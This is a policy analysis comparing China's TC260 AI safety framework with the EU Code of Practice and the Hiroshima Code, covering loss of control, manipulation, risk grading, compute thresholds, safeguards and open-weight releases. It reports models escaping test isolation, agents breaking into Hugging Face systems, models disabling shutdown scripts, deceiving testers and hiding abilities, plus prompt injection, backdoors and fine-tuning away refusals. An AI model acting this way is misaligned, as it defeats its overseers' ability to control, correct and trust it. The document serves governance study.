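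Both Chinese and American models have got around limits placed on them. AsiaOne reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolation of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI agents that had escaped their own limits broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face said it then used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. This use is an example of the defensive value the Hiroshima Code mentions.

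The EU Code defines cyber offence by what a model enables others to do, so an attack that an agent starts on its own fits the Code's definition of loss of control better. Matching the documents by their headings would therefore lead to comparing the wrong provisions.

### Loss of control

The EU Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including a mismatch between a model's aims and human intentions or values. The comparable entry in version 3.0 of TC260's framework instead describes how a model may behave. To complete a task, it may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

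| Behaviour | EU Code | Hiroshima Code | TC260 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists shutdown or correction | Yes | Not named | 3.0, as a reported fault in some models |
| Deceives people | Yes | Not named | 3.0, in the form of deceiving testers |
| Copies itself | Yes | Yes | 1.0 and 2.0, as a future possibility |
| Improves itself or builds other models | Yes | Training other models | 3.0, in the preface |
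| Seeks power or resources | Yes | Not named | 1.0 and 2.0 for power; 3.0 for permissions and resources |

The Chinese and European texts overlap heavily here, more than their headings suggest. The Hiroshima Code, the oldest of the three documents, differs from both. Its entry on self-replication doesn't cover a model that disables its own shutdown script but never copies itself. A company could still report that behavior under the Code's general call to identify risks, but the list wouldn't prompt the company to look for it.

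The Chinese and European definitions can classify the same incident differently, because TC260's is based on the model's conduct and the European one on the result. If a model takes a permission it was never given, and an engineer notices and revokes it, the model has departed from expectations in TC260's sense, but people have not lost control of it in the European sense. The Chinese entry therefore covers a larger number of minor incidents. The European definition is harder to apply because it requires judging whether such incidents could add up to a model that nobody can stop.

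Version 1.0 of TC260's framework also included a scenario of AI that seeks power. Version 2.0 added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the start of that scenario, AsiaOne reports. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing professor who wrote a commentary on version 2.0, said its new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival, according to China Daily.

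Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by loss of control as Western researchers do. President Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But it found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match what its developers intend. Xi also distinguished between inherent and derivative risks, terms that TC260 uses for two of its risk classes. He may have meant that the danger can come from the model itself and not just from its users.

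In version 3.0, TC260 writes that inadequate alignment during training can leave a model without a firm grasp of its safety rules, which matches the Western use of the term. But in another entry, it says that false or biased training data affects the alignment of a model's values and may even lead it to produce illegal information. So alignment, like anquan, covers more in the Chinese text than it usually does in English-language safety research. A Chinese laboratory could report progress on alignment because its model had become better at avoiding banned subjects.

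### Manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the weakest match of the EU Code's four risks. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework listed two "cognitive" risks. One was "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people only what they already like or believe. The other was "cognitive warfare", which included fake news and videos, interference in other countries' internal affairs, and automated social media accounts that shape public values. Version 3.0 also lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the dangers of human-like robots that provide companionship or care.

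A foreign campaign that uses thousands of automated accounts to mislead voters would count as a risk on both sides, but the EU Code refers to harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, while version 1.0 of China's framework refers to sovereignty and social order. The difference matters for domestic campaigns. The European definition doesn't depend on who is behind the manipulation, so it could apply to a government that misled its own citizens. A definition based on social order is less likely to apply in that case, because the government decides what social order requires.

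Version 3.0 of China's framework lists a companion robot that exploits one lonely person's attachment as a risk. The EU Code would treat the same behaviour as a risk only if it reached people on a large scale. A chatbot that accurately describes a political event whose discussion is banned is not manipulating anyone, but in China it could fall under information content risks.

The Hiroshima Code does not list manipulation as a separate risk. It mentions disinformation as a threat to democratic values, which covers false claims but not a model that changes people's minds by using selective truths and predicting unusually well what will persuade them.

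### Supply cut-offs, information content and democratic values

TC260 says chips, software, tools and services may become unavailable, and it blames "certain countries". It accuses them of using technological monopolies and unilateral measures such as export controls to obstruct other countries' development and maliciously block the global AI supply chain. TC260 names no country, but the entry clearly refers to American restrictions.

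China's framework oddly lists export bans among the inherent risks of AI, beside hardware faults and insecure software components, although a ban is a foreign government's decision rather than a defect in a model. There is a practical argument for including them, since a developer that suddenly loses its chips or a software tool may have to switch to something less tested. But TC260's wording is about obstruction and development, and reads more like a diplomatic complaint. G7 and EU negotiators could hardly accept it in a shared list, because it describes some of their own governments' policies as a threat to safety. China has also introduced AI export controls, which Concordia AI covered in a briefing in October 2026.

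The entry on information content is only partly one-sided. The EU Code mentions illegal, hateful and false content among its examples, and the Hiroshima Code mentions disinformation. Neither mentions anything like "ideological security", one of the interests that TC260 said AI-generated content could threaten in version 1.0. Version 3.0 also links content risks to several technical faults. For example, an attacker may trick a model into producing illegal information, or poor training data may lead it to do so without any attack. The rules on what is illegal are separate, but these entries allow a developer to treat politically unacceptable output as an ordinary engineering fault.

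Only the Western documents list risks to democratic values. The Hiroshima Code lists threats to democratic values and human rights, and the EU Code makes fundamental rights one of its five types of risk. The closest equivalent in TC260's principles is the lawful rights of the public. Legislation grants those rights, whereas people in the EU can also rely on fundamental rights against the authorities. It's hard to see how the Chinese framework could include an equivalent of a test for harm to democratic processes.

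### Bias, privacy and employment

All three documents mention bias but treat it differently. Version 3.0 of China's framework presents it mainly as a technical weakness. Developers may build in their own preferences when they choose what a model measures and how much each factor counts, or their data may be poor or too uniform. Badly labelled data can make the problem worse, and so can synthetic data, which AI generates for training other models, because errors build up from one round to the next. Version 1.0 also covered the social side, warning that AI could sort people by behaviour, status or personality and treat them unequally.

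The Hiroshima Code lists bias among harms to individuals and communities. The EU Code treats it as an example of a risk to fundamental rights, which signatories must consider but may decide is not systemic for their model. The Chinese framework gives developers more detailed guidance on the causes of bias than the EU Code does, although people harmed by bias have better-defined rights in Europe than in China.

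Version 3.0 is also the most detailed of the three on privacy. TC260 lists unlawful collection of personal information and describes how a model can retain sensitive details in its parameters and reveal them in response to certain prompts. A separate entry covers false or incomplete statements about a person, which can damage that person's interests even if no data has leaked. European law similarly requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

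Version 3.0 lists several risks that China is not yet fully equipped to manage. When it came out, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told China Central Television that China still needed better compliance rules and technical tools for risks that cut across AI, data security and personal information. Wang also said that there was no regular professional testing for corrupted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, or the guardrails that should stop harmful output.

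Employment appears almost only in the Chinese framework. Version 2.0 warns of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour, a risk missing from the Hiroshima Code's seven entries and the EU Code's four specified risks. The difference probably reflects the type of document more than how much each government cares about jobs. The two codes address developers, who can test a model for weapons knowledge before release but not for unemployment five years later. TC260 also writes for ministries, which can influence the labour market.

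### Shared categories and actual priorities

The Chinese list shows which risks experts and officials recognise, but not how they rank them. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox", for which TC260 sought consensus by gathering views from across the AI community. In such a process, adding another risk is usually easier than agreeing which ones matter most.

China's binding rules are better evidence of its priorities than its voluntary framework, and they focus mainly on political content. Sheehan and Singer treat data privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns, and they list weapons, cyber offence and loss of control as neither main nor secondary concerns. According to Concordia AI, the AI provisions China added to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new binding duties for developers and did not directly address misuse for cyberattacks.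 TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, from autumn 2025, don't explicitly address frontier risks either.

The people who build AI in China seem to have adjusted to this. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that they still concentrate on American chip restrictions, content compliance, rules for human-like AI services, copyright in training data, and filing (registering a generative AI service with the CAC). According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. It is therefore interested in frontier risks, but seems to give more weight to dangers it can already measure.

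This evidence is ageing quickly. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda even before Anthropic's Mythos model, although the government had not made up its mind about it. In May 2026, the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to AsiaOne, the guidelines require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. These guidelines are much more specific than the early warnings about self-aware machines. Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

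The Hiroshima Code and the EU Code describe the risks of weapons and cyberattacks in similar wording. However, an organisation that follows the Hiroshima Code can decide that a listed risk isn't relevant to its tests, which a signatory of the EU Code can't do with the four risks specified there.

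## How each document decides whether a risk is too great

China's Framework calls for companies and regulators to sort uses of AI into grades and take stricter measures for the higher grades. Under the EU Code, a developer tests its model against limits it has set itself and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Hiroshima Code calls for a risk assessment but leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

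### The Chinese grades

LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* reports that in version 1.0, TC260 proposed sorting AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and setting up a system to test and assess their risk levels. TC260 did not name any levels. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted this with the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for each of four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). In version 1.0, TC260 also suggested that the authorities register systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain threshold, but it gave no figure.

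Version 2.0 set out five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. An assessor chooses a level by considering the application scenario (what people use the AI for, and where), the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps these factors in its principles, allows for others, and says that countermeasures should match the risk level.

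The names of the upper four grades closely resemble those Chinese law uses to grade the severity of natural disasters and other emergencies, from ordinary to especially major. TC260's three named factors, scenario, intelligence and scale, don't include the probability of harm, which matters for rare disasters. An assessor who used only those factors might rank loss of control higher than did the think tank described in AI Safety in China's report, which ranked it lower because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

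Sector regulators adapt the grading scheme and companies assess themselves first, so the company that runs a service would probably propose its own grade, using criteria from its industry's regulator. TC260 doesn't assign the grades. A grade could also change later. Li Yangchun told China Central Television that testers should adjust the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology develops, with staged assessments and emergency tests throughout.

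The formal standard that TC260 opened for drafting in September 2025 should make the grades more precise. The last step SESEC reported was inviting experts to help write it. The standard's title refers to grading methods for "Artificial Intelligence Application", so it appears to cover uses of AI and not the underlying models. It is separate from the emergency guidelines that Concordia AI described, which grade incidents. The two grades can differ because a company could run a high-risk application for years without a serious incident.

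### The European sequence

The EU procedure starts with how much computation went into training the model. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

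6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵

That is three times the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

A provider that has signed the safety and security chapter then takes four steps:

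1. It identifies the risks and describes scenarios in which each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses them. It tests the model, gathers other evidence, such as data on past incidents, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It compares the results with its written acceptance criteria, under Measure 4.1 of the Code.
4. It decides whether to proceed, under Measure 4.2.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. A tier is a measurable level of danger, described mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the developer has to describe a more dangerous level before the model reaches it. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be a model that can explain published methods, and a higher tier might be one that can guide a novice past the steps where untrained people usually fail.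 For risks outside these four, the developer may use different criteria if tiers don't fit.

The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and why this approach keeps people safe. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the measure, the developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail. A model can therefore reach a high tier and still pass if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

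A single overall score for a model would hide differences between types of risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the risk policy of Elon Musk's AI company, explains that greater hacking ability raises the risk of a cyberattack but barely affects the risk that a model helps someone produce a biological agent. A developer with separate tiers for each risk can respond to greater hacking ability without treating the model as more dangerous in every respect.

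If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer not to proceed with development, release or use until the risk is acceptable. The developer can add safeguards, restrict access and assess the model again. According to Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025), companies must carry out assessments at milestones they set in advance, so a company may have to decide several times whether to proceed before it releases a model.

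### Assessment without a limit

The Hiroshima Code sets no grades or tiers, and no computation threshold above which a system counts as advanced. It says organisations should deal with the risks they find, but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Two developers could therefore test the same model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and both be following the Code.

The first version of the OECD's questionnaire asked organisations how they define and classify risks, including "unreasonable" ones. A reader can therefore at least compare a company's stated limit with its later decisions.

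Signatories of the EU Code commit not to proceed if they find a risk unacceptable, and the Hiroshima Code has no equivalent rule. Prović argues that the EU Code and voluntary agreements such as the Hiroshima Code largely agree on what developers should do but differ on how they should do it. The EU Code specifies which risks to test for, when to test and how to document the results. Prović's argument describes testing fairly but understates the difference in what happens after testing.

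### One model in two settings

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fifty million people use it through a chat service, and a power company uses it to help a few hundred engineers run an electricity grid. The developer also sells access in the EU, which brings the model under the AI Act.

Under the TC260 framework, the two uses would receive separate grades. The chat service has very many users but a fairly ordinary setting. The power company's setting is much more sensitive, and its scale could be a few hundred people if the assessor counts only users, or every household on the grid if the assessor counts everyone a failure could affect. An assessor might reasonably grade the chat service as a considerable risk and the grid system as a major one. Another assessor could defend different grades, because the three factors don't show how much weight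 each should have. If the engineers used the model only to summarise maintenance reports, the power company's grade could well be lower than the chat service's.

Under the EU Code, the provider makes one assessment of the model, which takes both uses into account. The model is above the threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, regardless of the 50 million users or the electricity grid. If the power company trained the model further on its own data, it would also count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines, but only if that training used more than a third of the original training computation.

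Now suppose the developer's tests show that the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and that users can easily get around the safeguards. The developer would have to find the risk unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 would prevent it from offering the model in the EU as before, even to customers with no interest in biology. The developer might still be able to supply the power company under tight restrictions, if those made the risk acceptable.

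The EU also grades applications, but in a part of the AI Act that the EU Code does not cover. The Act classifies AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. This category is the closest European counterpart to a TC260 grade for the grid system.

A developer following the Hiroshima Code would consider the grid because of the Code's entry on the control of physical systems, and the chat service because of its entry on weapons. The developer would then decide for itself whether either risk was too great.

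Changing one fact at a time shows what each procedure responds to:

| Change to the example | TC260 grades | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The chat service has 50,000 users instead of 50 million | Its grade may fall | The presumption still applies |
| The developer trains an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations | Probably the same | No presumption, but the Commission could designate the model |
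| The power company lets the model operate switches | The power company's grade probably rises | The AI Act's high-risk rules may apply, and the developer may need new risk scenarios |
| Tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen | The chat service's grade may rise, but perhaps not the power company's | The model may reach a higher tier, which affects both uses |

The differences arise because some dangers come from the model itself and others from how it is used. Every copy of the model, including one stolen from the power company's servers, contains knowledge of pathogens. The danger of a blackout exists only where someone has connected the model to a grid. The developer can't foresee every connection its customers will make, and the power company probably has no one who can test the model for biological weapons risks.

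The timing of assessment also differs. A developer can test a model's abilities before release but can only forecast its scale of use. A chat service may grow from no users to millions within months, so an assessor who relied on current numbers at launch would give the service its lowest grade just before it spread. The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines apply to a model's abilities, so they are closer to the EU's tiers than to TC260's grades.

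### Vague grades, self-set limits and a crude threshold

Sheehan and Singer found the grading scheme in version 2.0 too high-level, and Chinese researchers have made a similar complaint about grading schemes for language models in general. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, describe the existing schemes as fragmented and propose a more concrete method. AI tools and human experts together record real incidents on standard "risk label cards". They then grade the risks as high, medium or low using an adapted form of DREAD, a software security method that originally rated damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, the number of people affected and how easily an attacker could find the flaw. This would give assessors something more definite to work with than three broad factors, although the scores still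 depend on expert judgement.

TC260 never presented the scheme as finished. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, said that the framework was "exploring" methods of grading risk. Technical standards and sector rules can add the detail, and an electricity regulator knows better than a cybersecurity committee what a serious grid failure looks like. This reasoning works well for a power company but is less convincing for a chat service that people use for medical questions, legal advice and homework, because no single sector's regulator oversees all of those uses.

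The EU Code's procedure is more precise, but signatories choose their own limits. Companies' existing policies give some reason for concern about this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on stating a maximum risk as a probability and severity of harm, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

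Numerical limits are not enough by themselves. xAI had set two, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of company policies. Its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have met the second limit. The institute found that neither number was linked to a specific threat scenario or safeguard. Anthropic described its thresholds in words and admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific one, so readers could at least see how weak the evidence was.

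The EU did not set the limits itself. Prović, an AI Office official writing in a personal capacity, explains that detailed rules soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The science is also immature. Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion. It would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas they studied, and 75% for governance, such as who makes decisions and who oversees them. Regulators could therefore demand better decision-making now, but would find few good examples of how to set a limit on risk.

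The Code is also stricter than many of the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, because it requires measurable tiers and a written justification, which the AI Office can challenge. The protection this offers depends on whether the Office has the experts to recognise a tier set too high and is willing to reject it. Prović considers both the expertise and the political will open challenges.

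The compute threshold also has critics, including Prović, who calls it a "crude proxy". The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover five to 15 providers at a time, but in July 2025 the threshold would have captured about 33 models. One provider may have several models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the threshold seems to cover more than the drafters intended.

The threshold can also miss capable models. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading models. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less informative.

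The best argument for the threshold is that it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and two engineers will get roughly the same answer, which they are unlikely to do for TC260's "level of intelligence". The threshold also determines only who must carry out a full assessment, not whether a model is too dangerous.

The threshold's two kinds of error have very different consequences, however. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to spend time on paperwork, whereas the developer of a dangerous model below it has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission notices the model and designates it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but raising it to spare harmless models would also increase the number of dangerous models that fall below it.

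## Safeguards and the release of open model weights

A developer that finds a serious risk can change the model, put controls around it or keep it from the public. TC260 tends to name specific safeguards, such as an emergency stop, while the EU Code mostly sets an outcome and lets the developer choose how to reach it. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Developers of open-weight models give up that control because anyone can download, run and alter the weights (the model's trained parameters). Most leading Chinese developers publish weights.

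### Safeguards on the model and its use

Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0's main measures against extreme risks, besides the removal of weapons data, are human control at critical stages, circuit breakers and one-click controls. In a system that makes payments, human control could mean a person approves every transfer above a certain sum. A circuit breaker could halt the system if it attempted a hundred transfers in a minute, and a one-click control would let an employee halt it at any time.

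An inspector can test a stop control by using it mid-task and checking whether everything the system started also stops. Human control is harder to test, because someone first has to decide which stages are critical, and a person who approves 500 requests a day may no longer read them. Version 3.0's text box describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, so the stop control also has to be somewhere the model can't change it.

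In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep agents' behaviour under control. It also lists defences in the text box on cyberattacks. Isolation from other systems is easy to check because a tester can see whether the agent reaches an outside network. Testers can't judge whether live monitoring is adequate until someone decides how quickly it has to catch a bad action.

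Technical guides give more exact instructions. OpenClaw, an agent that people can install on a computer or a cloud server, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Cybersecurity authorities warned of malicious plug-ins and of hidden instructions on web pages that could make it leak data. TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The committee also set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its priorities for the year included standards for agents and guardrails.

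Under Commitment 5 of the EU Code, a signatory applies safety mitigations throughout the model's life to keep systemic risks acceptable. It can filter training data, screen requests and answers, train the model to refuse, or give access to vetted users first. The mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, but no single one is compulsory, so a signatory could comply without a one-click stop control if its other safeguards reduced the risk enough. A working stop control doesn't show how much risk remains, so a Chinese developer could install one and still have a dangerous model.

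The EU approach produces more evidence for the regulator than for the public. Each signatory writes a report on its model justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regrets that signatories are required to publish only summaries, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. Even then, they publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

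The Hiroshima Code suggests rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. An organisation can show that it runs such a scheme, but the Code gives no measure of whether the organisation's safeguards are good enough.

### Protection against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the controls on the developer's service. Under Commitment 6 of the EU Code, signatories protect their models and physical infrastructure so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, the commitment covers general security, storage of unreleased weights, the interfaces through which staff and software access them, insider threats, and checks that the protection works.

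Under the Code, each signatory defines its own security goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should withstand, and then takes measures to meet it. A goal that covers criminal gangs and dishonest employees requires much less than one that covers a foreign intelligence service. Companies' policies from 2025 show that this leaves them a lot of discretion. The institute found that Anthropic stated which attackers its standard did and didn't cover. Google referred to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, but didn't specify how it would reach them because it expected the measures to change.

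Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each strong open-weight release from a Chinese laboratory can therefore reduce the number of European and American models that the commitment protects.

In version 3.0, TC260 lists theft of weights among the risks of computing infrastructure. Flaws or backdoors in chips, the software that schedules work on them, or the networks that link data centres could let an attacker steal weights, alter a model or hijack its training. The Hiroshima Code recommends protecting model weights and other assets through physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.

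| Requirement | What an inspector can check | What remains an aim |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 2.0: no sensitive weapons data in training | The filtering method and samples of the filtered data | That nothing sensitive is left |
| TC260 2.0: human control at critical stages | Whether the system waits for approval | That the person understands what they approve |
| TC260 2.0: circuit breakers and one-click control | Whether they stop the system in a test | That they would stop a model that resists |
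| EU Code, Commitment 5: safety mitigations | Test results and the written justification | That the developer's idea of acceptable risk is sound |
| EU Code, Commitment 6: security mitigations | Access controls and the results of simulated break-ins | That the developer prepared for the right attackers |
| Hiroshima Code: mitigation and security | Whether a participating company answered the OECD's questions | That the safeguards exist and work |

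The Chinese stop controls are among the easiest items in the table to test, but an inspector has no general right to test them until a standard or regulation requires it.

### What a developer loses by publishing weights

When people use a model through a website or a programming interface, every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can keep logs, screen requests with a separate program, suspend an account and correct a fault for everyone at once. People who download the weights run the model on machines the developer doesn't control, and must set up any such safeguards themselves.

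In its risk policy of December 2026, DeepSeek acknowledges that the guardrails on its servers don't come with the released weights and that it has less control over later use (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). It therefore assesses the hosted service and the release of weights separately, and tests models without those guardrails before it publishes them.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps more, because the refusals are part of the weights. But a user can undo this training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns of this risk and adds that nobody can contain a model after its release.

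A developer cannot recall open model weights because it can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's machines. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, add that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Releasing a repaired version doesn't solve this, since a criminal who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install the repair.

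Removing weapons data is the measure in version 2.0 that remains most effective after a model's weights are published. A downloader can't switch it off, though they can supply the missing material through a search tool or further training. Human control and emergency stops depend on whoever runs the copy, because a Chinese developer can't shut down a model that someone else is running in another country.

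Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from an American think tank, gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common compressed format, the weights alone need:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

The model's weights alone would fill the memory of 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A home computer can't run the model, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips. Many ordinary users will rely on hosting companies, which could keep logs and filter requests. Regulators therefore keep some influence over large-scale use of an open model, but much less over a determined attacker.

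### Rules for publishers and downloaders

Version 2.0 has one countermeasure for open models, which is to assess more closely how their flaws spread. This might help a company that builds on an open model learn about its faults, but it does little to stop someone who wants a malicious model.

TC260 describes the problem more precisely in version 3.0, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. It says people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models on four grounds: their developers alone design the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders have trouble auditing them, and users can't adjust them. TC260 doesn't rank either type of release above the other.

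In the television interview carried by 华侨网, the interviewer said that Version 3.0 also strengthens safety management of the open-source ecosystem and sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Neither the interviewer nor Wen Yuheng listed the prohibited acts. A ban on misuse is easier to enforce against a Chinese company that runs a public service than against an anonymous user or anyone abroad.

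Tampered models can also harm the people who download them. TC260 warns that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. A company that downloads a modified copy from an unofficial source could install a backdoor without knowing. Regular testing might catch it, but the lack of such testing is one of the gaps that Wang Zhiwei described to China Central Television.

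Under the EU's AI Act, providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes the same limit for the matching part of the Code. DeepSeek V3, at about a third of the computation threshold for systemic risk, could have qualified for the exemption. A successor above the threshold would normally face the full duties.

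Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, have published model weights but asked outside hosting firms for a share of their revenue, according to Stanford University researcher Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* A licence with such a condition probably isn't free and open-source in the AI Act's sense, so a model can have open weights and still get no exemption.

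The EU Code doesn't forbid signatories from publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk. But under Commitment 5, a signatory must consider its release strategy and choose safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning. In practice, it would need to show that the risk is acceptable even if someone who downloads the model tries to remove the safeguards. Commitment 6, which covers theft of the weights, no longer applies once they are public. The Code's protection against risks from an open model therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

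The Hiroshima Code has no separate rule for open weights. Its advice to secure weights concerns theft and unauthorised access, so it doesn't prevent a company from deliberately publishing them. Its advice to monitor for misuse after release does apply to open models, but their publishers can only partly follow it, for example by collecting reports from users and researchers.

### The Chinese debate over openness

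Beijing has encouraged open weights but has not promised to always allow them. In his July 2026 speech, President Xi called for open source and openness, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these goals, and points out that the government could have stopped the release of models such as Kimi K3 if it had considered the risk unacceptable.

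The economic case for openness starts from China's shortage of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. If Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world help improve them. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a published model, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia's software.

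Openness also brings customers and influence. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so the company had to be open to enter the US market. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

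Technicians at Moonshot said their research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A company could stop publishing its best models just to earn more revenue, without any order from the government.

Another argument for releasing weights concerns security. A ministry, bank or army that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Gu Lingyun, a Peking University scholar, called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a discussion that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May. This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights but a weaker reason to give them to everyone, because a developer could supply those institutions privately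 under contract.

Gu also raised the main objection, that nobody can recall or trace published weights. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The first criterion is fairly narrow, but the second, read literally, would cover almost any good coding model, including those that defenders use to find and repair the same vulnerabilities.

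In response to such concerns, a senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the hardware to run the best models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. Webster similarly argues that an attacker also needs skill and resources, so a more capable open model changes the danger only from groups that already have everything else they need. Both arguments are stronger for national-scale cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where a small group might need only a few correct answers.

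Webster thinks that officials might respond to a biological threat with cleaner training data and trained refusals instead of a ban. However, downloaders can remove the refusals, so the cleaner data would have to provide most of the protection. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports DeepSeek's argument that open weights help defenders, who can run a model locally and build new safety tools. This benefit is real, but it depends on defenders repairing systems faster than attackers break into them.

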